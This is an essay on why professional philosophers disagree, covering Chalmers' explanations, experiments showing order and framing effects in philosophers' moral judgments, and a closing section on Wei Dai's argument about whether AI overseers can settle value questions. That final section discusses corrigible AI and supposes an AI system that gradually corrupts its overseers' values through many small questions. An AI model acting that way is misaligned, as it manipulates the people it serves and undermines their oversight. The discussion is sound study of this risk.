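Philosophers' favorite explanation is that questions become part of other fields once people know how to answer them, as happened with physics and economics, and philosophy is left with the questions nobody knows how to answer. Formal semantics, the mathematical study of meaning, is a fairly recent example, and a science of consciousness is gradually taking shape. Chalmers objects that this explains why the remaining questions as a group are unsettled, but not why any particular question remains. Similarly, a hospital's policy of discharging patients when they recover explains why everyone on its wards is ill, but not why a particular patient is still ill. Unless people settled some questions sooner by luck, something about the questions of free will or the mind made them harder to settle.

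Even with that gap, the explanation does a lot to protect philosophers' reputation. It is the main reason to expect competent people to disagree often, since even very able people will be divided over unsolved problems.

Another possibility is that there is no truth for philosophers to agree on. Astronomers' estimates of a planet's mass converge as instruments improve, because the planet has a mass. If there are no moral facts, we have no similar reason to expect moral opinions to converge, and people who hold rival ethical theories need not be failing at anything. Chalmers is somewhat sympathetic to anti-realism about ethics. But a lack of moral facts would not explain disputes about God, free will, or moral anti-realism itself. If anti-realists are right, most of the profession is wrong about that last question.

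People can also appear to disagree because they use words differently. One philosopher says we have free will, meaning that we often act on our own reasons without anyone forcing us. Another says we don't, meaning that nobody could have acted differently given exactly the same past. Both statements could be true. Chalmers thinks that the debate about free will has a significant verbal element, but that a real dispute often remains once people clarify their terms.

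One way to find out whether a dispute is merely verbal is to ban the disputed word. Suppose a health ministry stops asking whether patients "survive" brain emulation and instead asks whether a patient who fears pain should be afraid of an injury that the emulation will suffer next year. Philosophers would presumably still disagree, so this dispute does not seem to be merely verbal. Where disputes are verbal, philosophers agree more than they seem to. But noticing ambiguity is one of the skills they claim to have, so it would reflect badly on them if they had argued for decades without noticing it.

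Philosophers may go on disagreeing because the evidence is too far from their questions. For example, no scan or interview would show whether a patient survived being emulated. But much of science is also remote from observation, including claims about the distant past, and scientists still reach agreement. Mathematicians do too, with axioms partly taking the place of data. Chalmers asks why philosophers have no comparable starting points, and concludes that "distance from data" mostly restates the problem.

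Remoteness from data makes philosophers' disagreement weaker evidence of incompetence, because able people would struggle too. But it also gives us a separate reason to doubt that philosophers are very competent, because it makes mistakes harder to learn from. Weather forecasters can improve because they find out the next day whether they were right, while a metaphysician can work on personal identity for forty years without receiving that kind of correction.

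### Human psychology

The remaining explanations put more of the blame on people. Smith focuses on myside bias, the tendency, seen in the death penalty experiment, to favor one's existing view. Scientists are just as prone to it, but their methods limit its effects. Eighteenth-century chemists who believed that burning things release a substance called phlogiston kept adjusting their theory to fit new results. This became increasingly hard after Antoine Lavoisier's combustion experiments in the 1770s, and chemists had abandoned the theory by the early 1800s. Philosophers seldom face such results. They also disagree about what counts as evidence, including whether intuitions do, so a biased thinker can more easily choose evidence that suits a favored view.

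Smith expects this bias to matter most on questions where people start with strong convictions, such as God or the proper role of government, and less on abstract matters. The survey doesn't fit this prediction especially well. Few people have strong feelings about abstract objects before they study philosophy, yet philosophers are almost evenly split on whether such objects exist.

Philosophers may go on disagreeing partly because they become attached to views as students. Smith cites G. A. Cohen's observation that most of his contemporaries at Oxford believed in the analytic–synthetic distinction, while most of those who studied at Harvard, where W. V. Quine taught, did not. This suggests that where philosophers happen to train can shape what they firmly believe. Philosophers do sometimes give up views they are famous for defending, as Frank Jackson did with his best-known argument against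 physicalism, but Smith claims only that bias makes such changes rare.

Myside bias would be a shortcoming in philosophical competence, but its effect would vary by topic. Someone who judges arguments about God very badly might judge an argument about emulation fairly. A minister who has never thought about personal identity could even have an advantage over a metaphysician who has defended one theory of it for twenty years, provided the minister can follow the arguments.

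### Evolution and debunking

Natural selection favored ancestors who found food, avoided predators and got along with their neighbors, but it probably did little to favor those who thought clearly about personal identity. According to the evolutionary explanation, humans are bad at philosophy, as they are at smelling, because their ancestors got by without being good at it. Chalmers raises the obvious objection that those ancestors did not need abstract mathematics or theoretical physics either. An evolutionary explanation therefore has to identify something that philosophy requires and mathematics does not.

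Evolutionary debunking arguments challenge our values more specifically. Dale and Saad (2024) illustrate them in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment* with an example based on one from the philosopher Richard Joyce. Suppose you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, and then discover that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. Your belief might still be true by coincidence, but you have lost your reason for holding it, because the pill would have produced it whether or not it was true. Proponents of debunking arguments compare evolution to the pill. They claim that natural selection shaped our values but does not track moral truth, and conclude that our values are unjustified.

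Global versions of the argument apply to a whole domain, such as morality. Joyce argues that moral values come from an innate capacity that evolved to help people cooperate, so we can explain why people have them without supposing that they are true. Sharon Street argues that knowing moral truths would not have helped our ancestors reproduce, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if evolution had given us values that matched them. Street takes this as a reason to think that moral facts depend on our attitudes, much as the rules of etiquette depend on the manners people grow up with.

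Local versions apply only to certain values, and philosophers use them against their opponents. Joshua Greene argues that deontological values are less justified than consequentialist ones. A consequentialist can use an argument like this to dismiss the feeling that pushing the man off the footbridge is wrong, by calling it an evolved reaction to close-up violence. The deontologist can reply that concern for the five people on the track also has an evolutionary history. The argument assumes that evolution discredits one of these reactions more than the other, and this premise can also be denied.

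Debunking arguments explain unreliability much better than they explain disagreement. Humans share most of their evolutionary history, so if it has distorted our values, we should expect many people to make the same mistakes. A successful global debunking argument would therefore undermine moral beliefs that nearly everyone shares at least as much as the ones philosophers dispute. It would also imply that humans are less competent at ethics than the surveys suggest, because a consensus would be no more trustworthy than an even split.

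Whether any such argument succeeds is very controversial, and some critics think the same reasoning would discredit too many of our other beliefs. Dale and Saad point out that even an unsound argument can change how confident people should be. For example, someone who is choosing values for a powerful AI system, and has good but misleading evidence that evolution corrupted their own values, should not simply install those values.

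### Questions beyond human intelligence

Colin McGinn and Peter van Inwagen have both suggested that disagreement could also be a sign that humans have reached the limit of what they can understand. McGinn draws on Noam Chomsky's work on language. Children learn human languages easily because their minds are suited to such languages, and for the same reason they would struggle to learn one with a very different structure. If the rest of the mind is similarly specialized, people could be very good at physics and still be unable to solve the mind–body problem.

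Van Inwagen (2009) argues in *Metaphysics* that humans probably lack the intelligence to solve the problems of metaphysics. He asks readers to pretend that IQ tests measure the abilities that metaphysics needs. A species with an average IQ of 60 clearly could not solve these problems, and one with an average of 160 would be better placed than we are. There is no obvious reason for the minimum average to be around 90 or 95 rather than 130, 170 or 250. The lack of progress suggests that we are not far above the minimum, and being only just above it would be a coincidence, so we are probably below it.

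The strength of this argument depends on how widely the cutoff could vary. If, for illustration, it is equally likely to lie anywhere between 60 and 260, the chance that it is no higher than our average of 100 is 20%. If the range is instead 60 to 140, the chance is 50%. We have no good way to choose between these ranges. The argument also compares the averages of whole species, although people far above the average do most of the work on hard intellectual problems, and they build on the work of earlier generations.

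Chalmers replies that the supposed coincidence has already happened in science and mathematics. Humans seem to be only just intelligent enough to do either well, yet they have answered an enormous range of questions in both. Perhaps we sit at a threshold where a species can answer a very wide range of questions if it has enough time. One reason to believe in such a threshold is that when a species can write down and teach its results, nobody has to solve a hard problem from scratch. A small difference in intelligence would then lead to a huge difference in what a species can eventually find out.

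The reply removes van Inwagen's reason for thinking that we are probably below the cutoff, but it does not show that we can do philosophy. Chalmers thinks we don't know whether we can. He recommends that philosophers assume their questions are answerable and keep working. That is sensible advice for philosophers, but it does not give the ministry an answer.

As far as Chalmers can tell, the most able philosophers disagree about the big questions roughly as much as the rest of the profession does, which fits the pessimistic view fairly well. If the answers were only slightly too hard for the typical philosopher, we might expect the most able ones to be closer to agreement. Either the answers are well out of reach or something other than ability is missing. Anti-realism would also explain the pattern, since greater ability can't help philosophers find the facts about these questions if there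 are none.

A fixed limit on human intelligence is the explanation that most strongly supports inferring incompetence from disagreement. Even so, it would not necessarily mean that humans are worse at philosophy than other possible minds. Chalmers allows that some questions might be hard for any mind, though he sees no particular reason to expect this. If the problem is only the level of human intelligence, enhanced humans or more intelligent artificial beings might eventually find the answers.

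### Rewards for disagreeing

Academic philosophers need publications to get and keep their jobs, and it is hard to publish a paper that simply agrees with an earlier one. A young philosopher therefore has more to write about after finding a flaw in a famous argument than after finding it completely convincing. An essay in the magazine The Philosopher warns that as long as advancement depends on novelty, self-interest will probably distort judgments about what is new. Philosophers have also become comfortable with the resulting disagreement. *Disagreement in philosophy* (2022) observes that they make the strongest arguments they can without expecting others to agree, and defends them for welcoming disagreement when it is responsible.

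These incentives can produce error as well as disagreement. *Philosophical Error and the Economics of Belief Formation* (2015) argues that academics often err because they are rewarded for defending publishable ideas, and that philosophy probably suffers from this. It also argues that philosophers commit a version of the base-rate fallacy, which is ignoring how common something is to begin with. To use invented figures, suppose that one in ten new philosophical theses is true, and that clever people can find a convincing argument for 80% of the true theses and 30% of the false ones. Out of 100 theses, 8 true ones and 27 false ones would have convincing arguments, so a thesis with a convincing argument would have only a 23% chance of being true.

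Scientists need publications too, so incentives alone can't explain why philosophers agree less. Chalmers finds it hard to believe that careers and funding account for the whole difference between the human genome project and the mind–body problem. More plausibly, incentives do more damage when questions are far from the data, because nobody can run an experiment to refute a philosopher who defends a false view for professional reasons.

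Authors might not even believe what they publish. In *Publishing, Belief, and Self-Trust*, Plakias defends their right to publish claims they don't believe. In one example, Rayna, a talented but insecure graduate student, publishes a dissertation chapter on her adviser's recommendation. Critics attack it and she loses confidence in it, but she keeps defending it because her new job depends on it. Her argument is in fact correct. Plakias worries that requiring belief would keep people like Rayna out of print and favor the overconfident. Some of Plakias's critics reply that authors with doubts should make more modest claims. Plakias doubts that modest claims would attract as much attention, and adds that someone who distrusts her own judgment can't rely on it to decide how modest to be.

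If many philosophers were like Rayna, two published papers with opposite conclusions would not show that their authors disagreed. But Plakias concedes that most authors probably believe what they publish. The belief may also come after the writing. People who have to defend a position become more convinced of it and worse at seeing its flaws, which psychologists call advocacy bias. Two equally able students who started with no opinion could therefore end up sincerely disagreeing because they found gaps in the literature on opposite sides.

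Philosophers can have respectable reasons to defend a view they think is probably false. Barnett, in *Philosophy Without Belief*, imagines a team of five people who vote on the answer to a yes-or-no logic problem. The best player is right 90% of the time and the other four are each right 75% of the time, independently of one another. The team is right 90% of the time if everyone copies the best player, but about 93% of the time if everyone votes for their own answer and the majority decides. A player who disagrees with the best one should therefore vote for their own answer, even though it is probably wrong. Barnett thinks philosophers should choose their views in a similar way, by considering the arguments and setting aside what their colleagues think.

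Another of Barnett's examples is closer to the ministry's problem. Forty-five of fifty doctors think drug X is the best treatment for an illness, while Holly and four others favor drug Y. In similar past cases, the larger group has been right nine times out of ten. Holly should prescribe X, but it may make sense for her to research Y, since the group will learn more if somebody does. Anyone who read only the doctors' research would think they disagreed about how to treat patients, even though all fifty should prescribe X. A ministry that asks philosophers which theory of personal identity they defend might likewise get more varied answers than if it asked what they would do in the minister's place.

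Barnett's proposal gives less reason than Plakias's to think that disagreement is a poor guide to ability. Someone who sets other people's opinions aside is reporting how the arguments seem to them, which depends directly on how well they judge arguments. If two philosophers consider the same arguments this way and reach opposite conclusions about emulation, at least one of them has probably misjudged them, however low their confidence is once they take each other's opinions into account.

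The surveys also limit how much of the disagreement incentives can explain. Respondents were divided about ethics even though choosing deontology on a survey doesn't help anyone get a job. Careers could still have influenced their answers indirectly, through years of defending one side. But the surveys make it hard to argue that philosophers agree about ethics and only pretend to disagree in print.

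### What each explanation would mean for human competence

The table covers Chalmers' seven explanations, with the limits of human intelligence as a separate row.

| Explanation | Best example | Main objection | What it would imply about people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settled questions leave philosophy | Formal semantics | Doesn't explain why these particular questions remain | Little; able people would disagree too |
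| There is no truth to find | Ethical theory | Doesn't explain disagreement about anti-realism itself | Rival moralists may not be failing, but realists are mistaken |
| People talk past each other | Free will | A real dispute often remains | More agreement than appears, but poor at noticing ambiguity |
| The data are remote | Survival of emulation | Some sciences are remote from data too | The task is hard, and people get little chance to improve |
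| The profession rewards dissent | Papers written for a job | Scientists have careers too | Published disagreement understates ability |
| Human psychology | Myside bias | Scientists have the same minds | Real weakness, worst where people have firm convictions |
| Evolution | No survival advantage in metaphysics | The same is true of abstract mathematics | General weakness, which could include shared errors |
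| Questions exceed human intelligence | The mind–body problem | Humans may be just able enough, as in science | Fixed weakness without enhancement or help |

Several of these explanations are stronger in combination. Bias and career incentives, for example, have more influence when the data are remote. Such a combination would make philosophers less reliable than they could be, but not incapable, and would leave open how much better they might do with different habits and rewards.

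Such questions would probably divide competent people as well as incompetent ones, so a direct test of judgment could be much more informative than another survey of opinions. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that competent people pass a test 80% of the time and incompetent people pass it 20% of the time. If someone thinks there is a 54% chance that philosophers are incompetent, a pass would lower that to about 23%, and a failure would raise it to about 83%.

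## Experiments on philosophers' judgment

Experimenters can check whether philosophers' moral verdicts are consistent, even though there is no agreed set of correct answers to mark them against. If a philosopher would call the same act permissible or wrong depending on the order of the questions, at least one of those answers is mistaken. Even an anti-realist can accept this test, because someone who gives both answers has contradicted herself whether or not there are moral truths. Since about 2010, psychologists and philosophers have used it on professional philosophers, usually alongside people without philosophical training.

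### The order of the cases

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning*, gave short moral stories to professional philosophers, academics in other fields and non-academics. Some stories were about trolleys, some about moral luck (two people drive home equally drunk and only one kills somebody), and some about the difference between acting and failing to act (one person snatches a life preserver from a drowning swimmer and another merely keeps their own). The order of the stories changed the verdicts by similar amounts in all three groups.

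People judge versions of the trolley and footbridge cases differently depending on which they read first. A bystander flips a switch to save five people in one case and pushes a hiker to save them in the other. People who read about the switch first tend to find it acceptable and then condemn the pushing. People who read about the pushing first condemn it, and many then judge the switch more harshly too, as if to stay consistent. Among philosophers, 73% of those who read about the pushing first gave the two acts the same rating, compared with 54% of those who read about the switch first.

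Respondents then considered the Doctrine of the Double Effect, which holds that killing someone as a means is worse than killing someone as a side effect. Many deontologists use it to condemn only the pushing. Of the philosophers who had read about the switch first, 62% endorsed the doctrine, compared with 46% of those who had read about the pushing first. Some philosophers seem to have chosen a principle to fit reactions influenced by the order of the questions, although they are supposed to use principles to correct their reactions.

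Three years later, Schwitzgebel and Cushman tried to eliminate the effect in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015). They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, 94% of whom had doctorates, and 921 academics with graduate degrees in other subjects. Half of the participants were told to think of arguments on both sides and imagine other versions of the case, and had to wait 15 seconds before answering each question. Some participants read about using a lever to drop a person through a trapdoor instead of pushing someone.

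Order again mainly affected the rating of the switch case. On a scale from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad), with 4 as neutral, its average rating was 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came second. This difference of 0.62 standard deviations is fairly large for a psychology experiment. The rating for pushing changed by only 0.18 standard deviations. The next table shows the share of people who rated both of their cases the same.

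| Participants | Switch first | Switch second |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone who read about pushing | 24% | 45% |
| Everyone who read about the trapdoor | 46% | 70% |
| Ethics specialists, both versions | 26% | 56% |
| All other philosophers, both versions | 42% | 52% |

Participants were randomly assigned an order, so the gap between the columns is the minimum share of people whose answer depended on the order. Among ethics specialists, that share is at least 30%. The specialists did worse than other philosophers, but only 99 of them are in the comparison and the difference could be due to chance. There is no sign that they did better. There is also no sign that philosophers did better if they already knew the trolley problem (77% of them), said they had held a stable opinion about it (40%) or called themselves experts on it (20%).

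Participants who had to reflect took about twice as long as the others and were less likely to rate the two cases the same (39% against 54%), but the order of the cases influenced them just as much.

The effect on principles did not reappear in the second study, where 59% of philosophers endorsed the Doctrine of the Double Effect after reading about the switch first and 62% after reading about it second. Only 66 philosophers took the test under conditions close to the original ones, which is too few to show that the earlier result was a fluke. Responses on another principle did shift, with 32% of philosophers who had read about the trapdoor saying that harming someone face to face is morally better than harming them impersonally, compared with 22% of those who had read about the pushing. There is good evidence that order sways philosophers' verdicts on cases, but only mixed evidence that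 a questionnaire can sway their principles.

Learning is a less plausible explanation for these order effects in people who have taught the cases for years than in students who have never heard of trolleys. A student might reasonably learn something from the first case and apply it to the second. But learning cannot explain why the lesson experienced teachers draw should depend on which of two familiar cases they read a minute earlier.

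### Equivalent descriptions

The second study also used a famous puzzle from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. A disease will kill 800 people unless the authorities act. One program will save 200 of them. The other has a one in four chance of saving all 800 and a three in four chance of saving nobody. A second version describes the same programs in terms of deaths, so 600 people will die under the first program.

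When they read about lives saved, 32% of philosophers chose the gamble, but 79% did when they read about deaths. For the other academics, the figures were 43% and 83%. At least 47% of philosophers would therefore have chosen differently if they had read the other description. Philosophers who said they were familiar with such framing effects were as susceptible as everyone else.

Wording probably changes philosophers' minds less easily on other questions than this result suggests. Both programs save 200 people on average, so anyone who cares only about the expected number of deaths has no reason to prefer either, and a slight influence may be enough to decide the choice. The psychologist David Mandel has also suggested that people read "200 will be saved" as "at least 200" and "600 will die" as "at least 600", which would make their choices reasonable. Schwitzgebel and Cushman doubt this,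 partly because experts would presumably know that the numbers are meant to be exact.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite research in which intelligence analysts were more prone to this framing effect than college students. If people who assess risks for a living are also prone to it, philosophers' susceptibility is weak evidence that they are especially poor judges, but good evidence that they have no special protection against the effect.

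Horvath and Wiegmann (2021), in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, tested a wider range of biases. They built a moral story around each of five effects from research on decision-making and gave all five stories to moral philosophers and laypeople in a large, preregistered online experiment. In one story, a man on a pier can lure a shark away from five swimmers by making loud noises, but the shark will pass a fisherman and kill him. Half of the participants rated the claim that the man should make the noises, "which will result in the five swimmers being saved". For the other half, the claim ended with the fisherman's death instead.

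Taken together, the five manipulations changed both groups' answers. The effect looked smaller among philosophers, but the difference was not statistically significant, so chance could easily have produced it.

| What the experimenters varied | Laypeople | Moral philosophers |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the question mentions the saved or the killed | Clear effect | No detectable effect |
| Whether the outcomes of a gamble appear as gains or losses | Clear effect | Clear effect |
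| How people mentally group costs | Weak evidence | Weak evidence |
| Whether the choices include an inferior "decoy" option | Weak evidence | Weak evidence |
| Whether the person acting is "you" or someone else | No detectable effect | No detectable effect |

Horvath and Wiegmann think the philosophers' resistance in the shark story is a real advantage. They may be right, but finding a clear effect in laypeople and none in philosophers does not establish that the two groups differ. Wiegmann concedes in the comments that the laypeople's result would no longer be significant after correcting for testing several effects at once, although he would bet on it replicating. Nobody could have predicted without experiments which biases philosophers would resist, and they did worst on the gamble even though it is the best known of the five.

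### You or Jim

Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013), in *Moral intuitions*, had already tested the one manipulation that had no effect in Horvath and Wiegmann's experiment, which was whether the person in the story is "you" or someone else. They gave 62 philosophers at a conference and 40 undergraduates a story by Bernard Williams in which a traveler in a South American town comes upon soldiers about to shoot twenty villagers. The soldiers' captain offers to free nineteen of them if the traveler shoots one. The traveler was "you" for some participants and "Jim" for others. Tobia and colleagues also gave 49 philosophers a version of the switch case and compared their answers with those of undergraduates in an earlier study.

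| Judgment | "You" | Someone else |
|---|---|---|
| Undergraduates: the traveler must shoot | 19% | 53% |
| Philosophers: the traveler must shoot | 36% | 9% |
| Undergraduates: flipping the switch is permissible | 65% | 90% |
| Philosophers: flipping the switch is permissible | 89% | 64% |

Undergraduates were more willing to have Jim do the killing, while philosophers were more willing to do it themselves. Hardly any moral theory has different rules for you and Jim, so this looked like a bias that philosophical training had reversed but not removed. Tobia and a different group of colleagues later replicated the result in a study that also reported that a clean smell of Lysol influenced philosophers' moral judgments.

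The effect is probably not real. Each comparison among philosophers involved a few dozen people, so a handful of different answers would have eliminated it. Horvath and Wiegmann found no effect in either group with a much more sensitive test, and they cite another failed replication. Lists of biases found in philosophers should omit this one, or at least say that it has failed to replicate.

### Temperament

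William James wrote in 1907 that a philosopher's temperament gives "a stronger bias than any of his more strictly objective premises". Several researchers have since tried to measure this bias. Schulz, Cokely and Feltz, in *Persistent bias in expert judgments about free will and moral responsibility* (2011), examined compatibilism, the view that people can be free and responsible even if earlier causes determine everything they do. According to Pacific Standard's *Extraverts More Likely to Believe in Free Will*, they recruited 121 people through German mailing lists for academic philosophy and psychology. Participants read that brain chemistry completely causes our decisions, then that a man named John kills a shop owner for money. Extraverts, and warm people in particular, were more likely to say that John acted freely and was responsible.

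Warmth accounted for about 5% of the variation in answers after the researchers controlled for participants' knowledge of the debate. If half of people were warm and half were compatibilists, a link this strong would mean that about 61% of warm people and 39% of the others were compatibilists. Warmth could help keep a dispute going, but it leaves most of the disagreement unexplained.

The study is also probably weak evidence about experts. Participants averaged 1.5 points on a ten-question quiz about free will, which added a point for each right answer and subtracted one for each wrong answer. Knowing more did not remove the influence of warmth, but few of the participants can have known the subject well.

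In *The psychology of philosophy* (2021), Yaden and Anderson gave 314 philosophers, most of them professors, the questions from the first PhilPapers Survey and a set of psychological questionnaires. They found little or no sign that personality predicts philosophical views. However, they used only two questions to measure each personality trait. They also applied a strict correction for making 70 comparisons, so a correlation had to reach roughly 0.19 to count. The link with warmth in the German study was only slightly stronger than that, so Yaden and Anderson could have missed a similar one.

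Other traits did predict philosophers' views. Philosophers who were more interested in numbers were more likely to be consequentialists and to think the mind is physical. Those with lower well-being and more mental illness were more likely to think that determinism rules out free will. Those who had used psychedelics or marijuana tended to doubt that morality is objective. Those who had been through a transformative or self-transcendent experience tended to believe in God.

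These correlations don't show whether the trait or the philosophical view came first. A believer may be more willing than an atheist to describe an unusual experience as self-transcendent. A correlation with a trait also doesn't always indicate bias. Numerate people might follow certain arguments better, and some philosophers would count a religious experience as evidence. In an essay for general readers, *The prejudices of philosophers*, Yaden and Anderson say they don't doubt that philosophers reach their views mostly by weighing arguments impartially. Their survey neither confirms nor refutes that, because it did not measure how anyone weighed arguments.

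In *Great Minds Do Not Think Alike*, Byrd (2022) asked whether more reflective people hold different philosophical views, using two samples totaling 1,299 philosophers and laypeople. Reflection tests use questions with a tempting wrong answer. In one example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs five cents, but many people say ten, which would make the bat alone cost $1.10.

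People who scored higher on such tests were more likely to be atheists and to accept killing one to save five in the trolley case. Most of the links disappeared when Byrd controlled for education, numeracy, personality, age and gender. Among the few that remained, more reflective people were less likely to believe in God and more likely to think that science reveals the fundamental nature of the world. These links don't necessarily show that reflection favors the truth on these questions, since skill at arithmetic puzzles may have little bearing on whether someone is right about God.

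### How ethicists behave

In *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (2014), Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust found that ethicists did not behave clearly better than other philosophers or professors in other departments on any issue they examined. They asked 198 ethicists, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other departments about voting, giving to charity, donating blood and organs, replying to students' emails, keeping in touch with their mothers and eating meat, and checked the answers against records where they could.

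Sixty percent of ethicists said that regularly eating mammals is morally bad, compared with 19% of professors outside philosophy. Yet 37% of ethicists had eaten mammal meat at their last evening meal, not much below the 45% of professors outside philosophy. A replication with 417 professors in German-speaking countries again found that ethicists behaved no better on most issues, although they did report eating less meat. In a survey cited by Tobia and colleagues, philosophers did not expect ethicists to behave substantially better than their colleagues.

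These studies are better evidence about willpower and motivation than about judgment. A doctor who smokes can still be right about smoking, and the ethicists who condemned eating meat but ate it anyway may be right too. The health ministry wants good advice from its philosophers, whether or not they follow it themselves. Still, the studies undermine the idea that long training in ethics makes someone safer to put in charge.

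### The expertise defense

The early experiments on biased moral judgment mostly used students. Timothy Williamson and others replied that nobody would judge physics by how laypeople read instruments, and that trained philosophers are more likely to notice which details of a story matter. As Tobia and colleagues point out, this reply, known as the expertise defense, works only if philosophers' intuitive verdicts are better than other people's, not merely different.

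For order effects and the disease puzzle, the expertise defense now looks wrong. Researchers have tested philosophers on cases from their own textbooks and found them about as easy to sway as other academics. Horvath and Wiegmann think that at most a piecemeal version of the defense could survive, in which philosophers resist particular biases under certain conditions. Schwitzgebel and Cushman looked for a level of expertise that gives protection and did not find one. Someone could still hold that only the few true specialists count, and Schwitzgebel and Cushman would be surprised if Judith Jarvis Thomson changed her verdict on the trolley cases with the order of the questions.

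A more promising reply is that philosophers' skill lies in building arguments over years, publishing them, and revising them when colleagues find mistakes, rather than in giving quick verdicts on short scenarios. None of the experiments tested that skill, since even the participants who had to reflect spent only a minute or two on each case. Similarly, a chess grandmaster who blunders in one-minute games may still play very well when given two hours.

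There is some evidence for this kind of skill. Schwitzgebel and Cushman mention a study by Deanna Kuhn in which philosophy graduate students were much better at evaluating arguments and evidence than schoolteachers and other comparison groups, although the study included only five philosophy students. Jonathan Livengood and colleagues found in 2010 that people with philosophical training do better on reflection tests, including the bat and ball problem, than others with similar education. In *New Talk*, Byrd reports replicating the finding that people with philosophy doctorates are more reflective.

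Philosophy may attract people who already reason well. The best evidence that it also improves their reasoning comes from Michael Prinzing and Michael Vazquez, who in 2025 analyzed records of several hundred thousand American undergraduates. Philosophy majors did better than other students on tests of verbal and logical reasoning, even after adjustment for differences at college entry. But an older experiment found that 40 hours of lectures on formal logic did not help students with the Wason selection task, a simple logic puzzle about which cards to turn over to check whether a rule holds.

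Skill in argument also has limits, because arguments need premises, and in ethics many of the premises are judgments about cases. If a philosopher accepts that flipping the switch is permissible because of the order in which she first encountered the trolley cases, she may reason carefully for ten years and develop an excellent theory that still depends on that order.

These order effects would cancel out across the profession only if philosophers had encountered the cases in different orders. In the experiments, people who saw the switch case first were more likely to see a moral difference between the cases. If most teachers present that case first, their students may all lean toward seeing a difference.

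Philosophers are probably better than most people at telling whether a conclusion follows and at spotting a weak argument, but the experiments give no reason to think they are better at judging whether a moral premise is true.

### Where expertise grows

That pattern fits what psychologists know about how people become experts. Daniel Kahneman was known for documenting the errors of intuition, and Gary Klein for studying firefighters whose intuitions saved lives. In 2009 they wrote a paper together to find out where they disagreed, and found that they mostly agreed. They concluded that people develop trustworthy intuitions when their surroundings are regular enough to learn from and they get plenty of practice with quick, clear feedback. Firefighters and chess players meet both conditions, but people who pick stocks or predict distant political events do not. The confidence of people in this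 second group is a poor guide to whether they are right.

Philosophers get good feedback on some of their work. Teachers and colleagues quickly point out invalid arguments and offer counterexamples to proposed definitions of knowledge. But nobody finds out in the same way that their judgment about the footbridge dilemma was wrong. Schmittat and Burgmer (2020), in *Lay Beliefs in Moral Expertise*, note that some scholars infer from the lack of definite answers that moral expertise cannot exist. This inference goes too far, because some moral questions do have clear answers, and a lack of feedback makes a skill hard to acquire but not impossible.

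The feedback philosophers get is their colleagues' reactions. A graduate student who says something that everyone in the room finds absurd quickly learns not to say it again. This can make the student's answers more reliable only if the other people's judgments are already reliable. Otherwise the student learns to share their opinions, which may feel much the same as getting better at ethics.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman suggest that changing how a choice is presented, or training people with feedback, may reduce bias more than telling them to think harder. A ministry consulting forty philosophers about emulation could easily vary the presentation, describing emulation to half of them as a move to a new body and to the other half as destruction and copying. If the two groups gave very different advice, the ministry would know that the wording had influenced the advice, but not which group to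 believe.

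## Whether the people who direct AI can settle value questions

Philosophers would only advise the health ministry on emulation, however good their judgment is. The decision would be made by ministers, most of whom have never studied personal identity. How much this matters depends on how many philosophical questions people have to answer correctly for the future to go well, and on whether they can act sensibly on the ones they haven't answered.

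### The argument from philosophical difficulty

Wei Dai thinks people have to get many of these questions right. In *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*, Dai lists the ways a civilization with advanced AI might do so, assuming everything else about the AI goes well. Dai first thought of three, and became slightly more optimistic after other people suggested the last two in the table.

| Route to the right answers | What people would have to do well |
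|---|---|
| Answer all the important questions first, then program the answers into AI | Solve problems that philosophers have so far failed to solve |
| Work out how philosophical reasoning works, then program AI to do it | Solve metaphilosophy, and recognize the solution |
| Have AI learn philosophy from people or from simulations of them | Reason well enough to be good teachers |
| Stop technological progress after AI arrives but before people settle space, and think for thousands or millions of years | Agree to stop, keep the agreement, and go on thinking well |
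| Build AI that obeys its users, and rely on those who care about philosophy to get it right eventually | Care about the questions, protect their own values from corruption, and avoid disaster in the meantime |

Answering every question in advance would require the ability that the surveys give us reason to doubt. Solving metaphilosophy would replace many problems with one, but that one is also philosophical, and Dai admits in *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* to having made little progress on it alone. An AI that learned philosophy from people would presumably also learn their mistakes, such as judging two trolley cases differently depending on the order in which they are presented. A long period of reflection would give people more time but not more ability. Dai thinks the reflection would probably have to last at least a hundred years, and sees little strategic difference between that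 and a million.

Dai concludes that competition, coordination failures and human weaknesses make it hard to follow any of these routes without something going wrong. One commenter called this an argument from lack of imagination. Dai replied that the list contains only the routes people have found so far, but that finding only difficult approaches after working on a problem for some time is evidence that the problem is difficult. That seems right, though the evidence is fairly weak when so few people have looked.

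Five fragile routes can together offer a good chance of success. If each had a 20% chance of working, the chances were independent, and people could try all five, at least one would work 67% of the time. The figure would be much closer to 20% if a single weakness could ruin them all. An obvious candidate is that every route depends at some point on people telling good philosophical reasoning from bad. Dai's argument therefore relies more on people being poor at recognizing answers than on their being poor at finding them, which is what the surveys are evidence about.

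Dai also describes the positions of four unnamed acquaintances. One expects the first advanced AI to upload human minds quickly and then defer to the uploads on philosophical questions. This plan could work even if uploading kills people, because a copy of a philosopher could do philosophy as well as the original. But the copies would have the same biases and intelligence as the originals, so the plan would help mainly if philosophers just need more time. Another acquaintance has an unpublished idea for making AI philosophically competent and is pretty sure it will work, but is too busy to discuss it, which did not reassure Dai.

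### Corrigible AI and careful overseers

An AI system is corrigible if it accepts correction and shutdown by its human principals. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who was preparing a newsletter item on Dai's argument, was most optimistic about relying on corrigible AI. Shah expected that if AI did what its overseers wanted, and enough of them cared about getting philosophy right, they would succeed. Shah was very uncertain about this, and said it seemed to be a question about humans more than about AI.

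Dai replied that caring is not enough if AI can corrupt the values of the people it obeys. Someone might use AI to do this deliberately, but it could also happen by accident. For example, a system running a health service might ask ministers dozens of questions a day, each of which slightly changes what they consider normal. After a year, they might approve a policy that would have horrified them at the start.

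Shah treated deliberate corruption of values as a problem of incentives, which policy could address. Overseers who care about philosophy would know that values can also drift by accident, and could tell a corrigible system to be careful. The system might help them develop a theory of how questions corrupt values, and hold back the risky questions until the theory was ready.

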